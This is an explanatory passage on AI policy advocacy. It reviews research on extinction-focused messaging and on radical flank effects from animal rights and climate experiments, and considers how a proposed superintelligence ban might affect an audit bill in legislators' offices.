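Campaigns that talk only about extinction may recruit few supporters, even if they don't weaken concern about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that communication centred on existential risk hasn't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and can't see how the subject affects their lives. They found that concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

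### Do radical demands discredit moderate ones?

A group that wants audits might fear that another group's call to ban superintelligence will make the whole movement look unreasonable, or hope that it will make audits look modest. Sociologists call the more extreme group a radical flank, and studies of real movements have found inconsistent effects. A movement's radicals may become more extreme because the moderates are winning, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

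*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem with two experiments on 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied whether the first group had radical or moderate aims, and whether it used radical or moderate tactics. In the animal rights experiment, the radical aim was to end all human consumption of animals, and the radical tactics included blocking traffic and throwing animal blood on delivery trucks.

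When one group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. Participants thought the moderates less radical by comparison and identified with them more. The radical group itself lost support, even if its tactics helped the cause.

Radical aims had a much weaker effect. In the animal rights experiment, they made people identify slightly more with the moderate group but did not change their support for it. This result matters most for AI policy because supporters of a ban on superintelligence pursue a radical aim mostly by ordinary means, such as open letters and bills. On this evidence, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is unlikely to harm or help an audit bill much.

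Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments may have made participants more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about both within minutes. After a longer gap, people may stop distinguishing between them. Opponents can encourage this by telling a legislator's office that everyone who wants audits secretly wants a ban. The participants were also members of the public, whereas a legislative director must consider which groups her legislator will have to appear beside at a press conference.

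The blank stares that Green-Lowe reported are evidence of how offices react to a group that makes a radical demand itself, and this is consistent with the loss of support in the experiments. They don't show how an office will receive a moderate group the week after another group has asked for the ban. The moderate group could find out with little effort by recording, for each meeting, whether the staffer had already heard from the other group and whether that made her more or less willing to look at the audit text.
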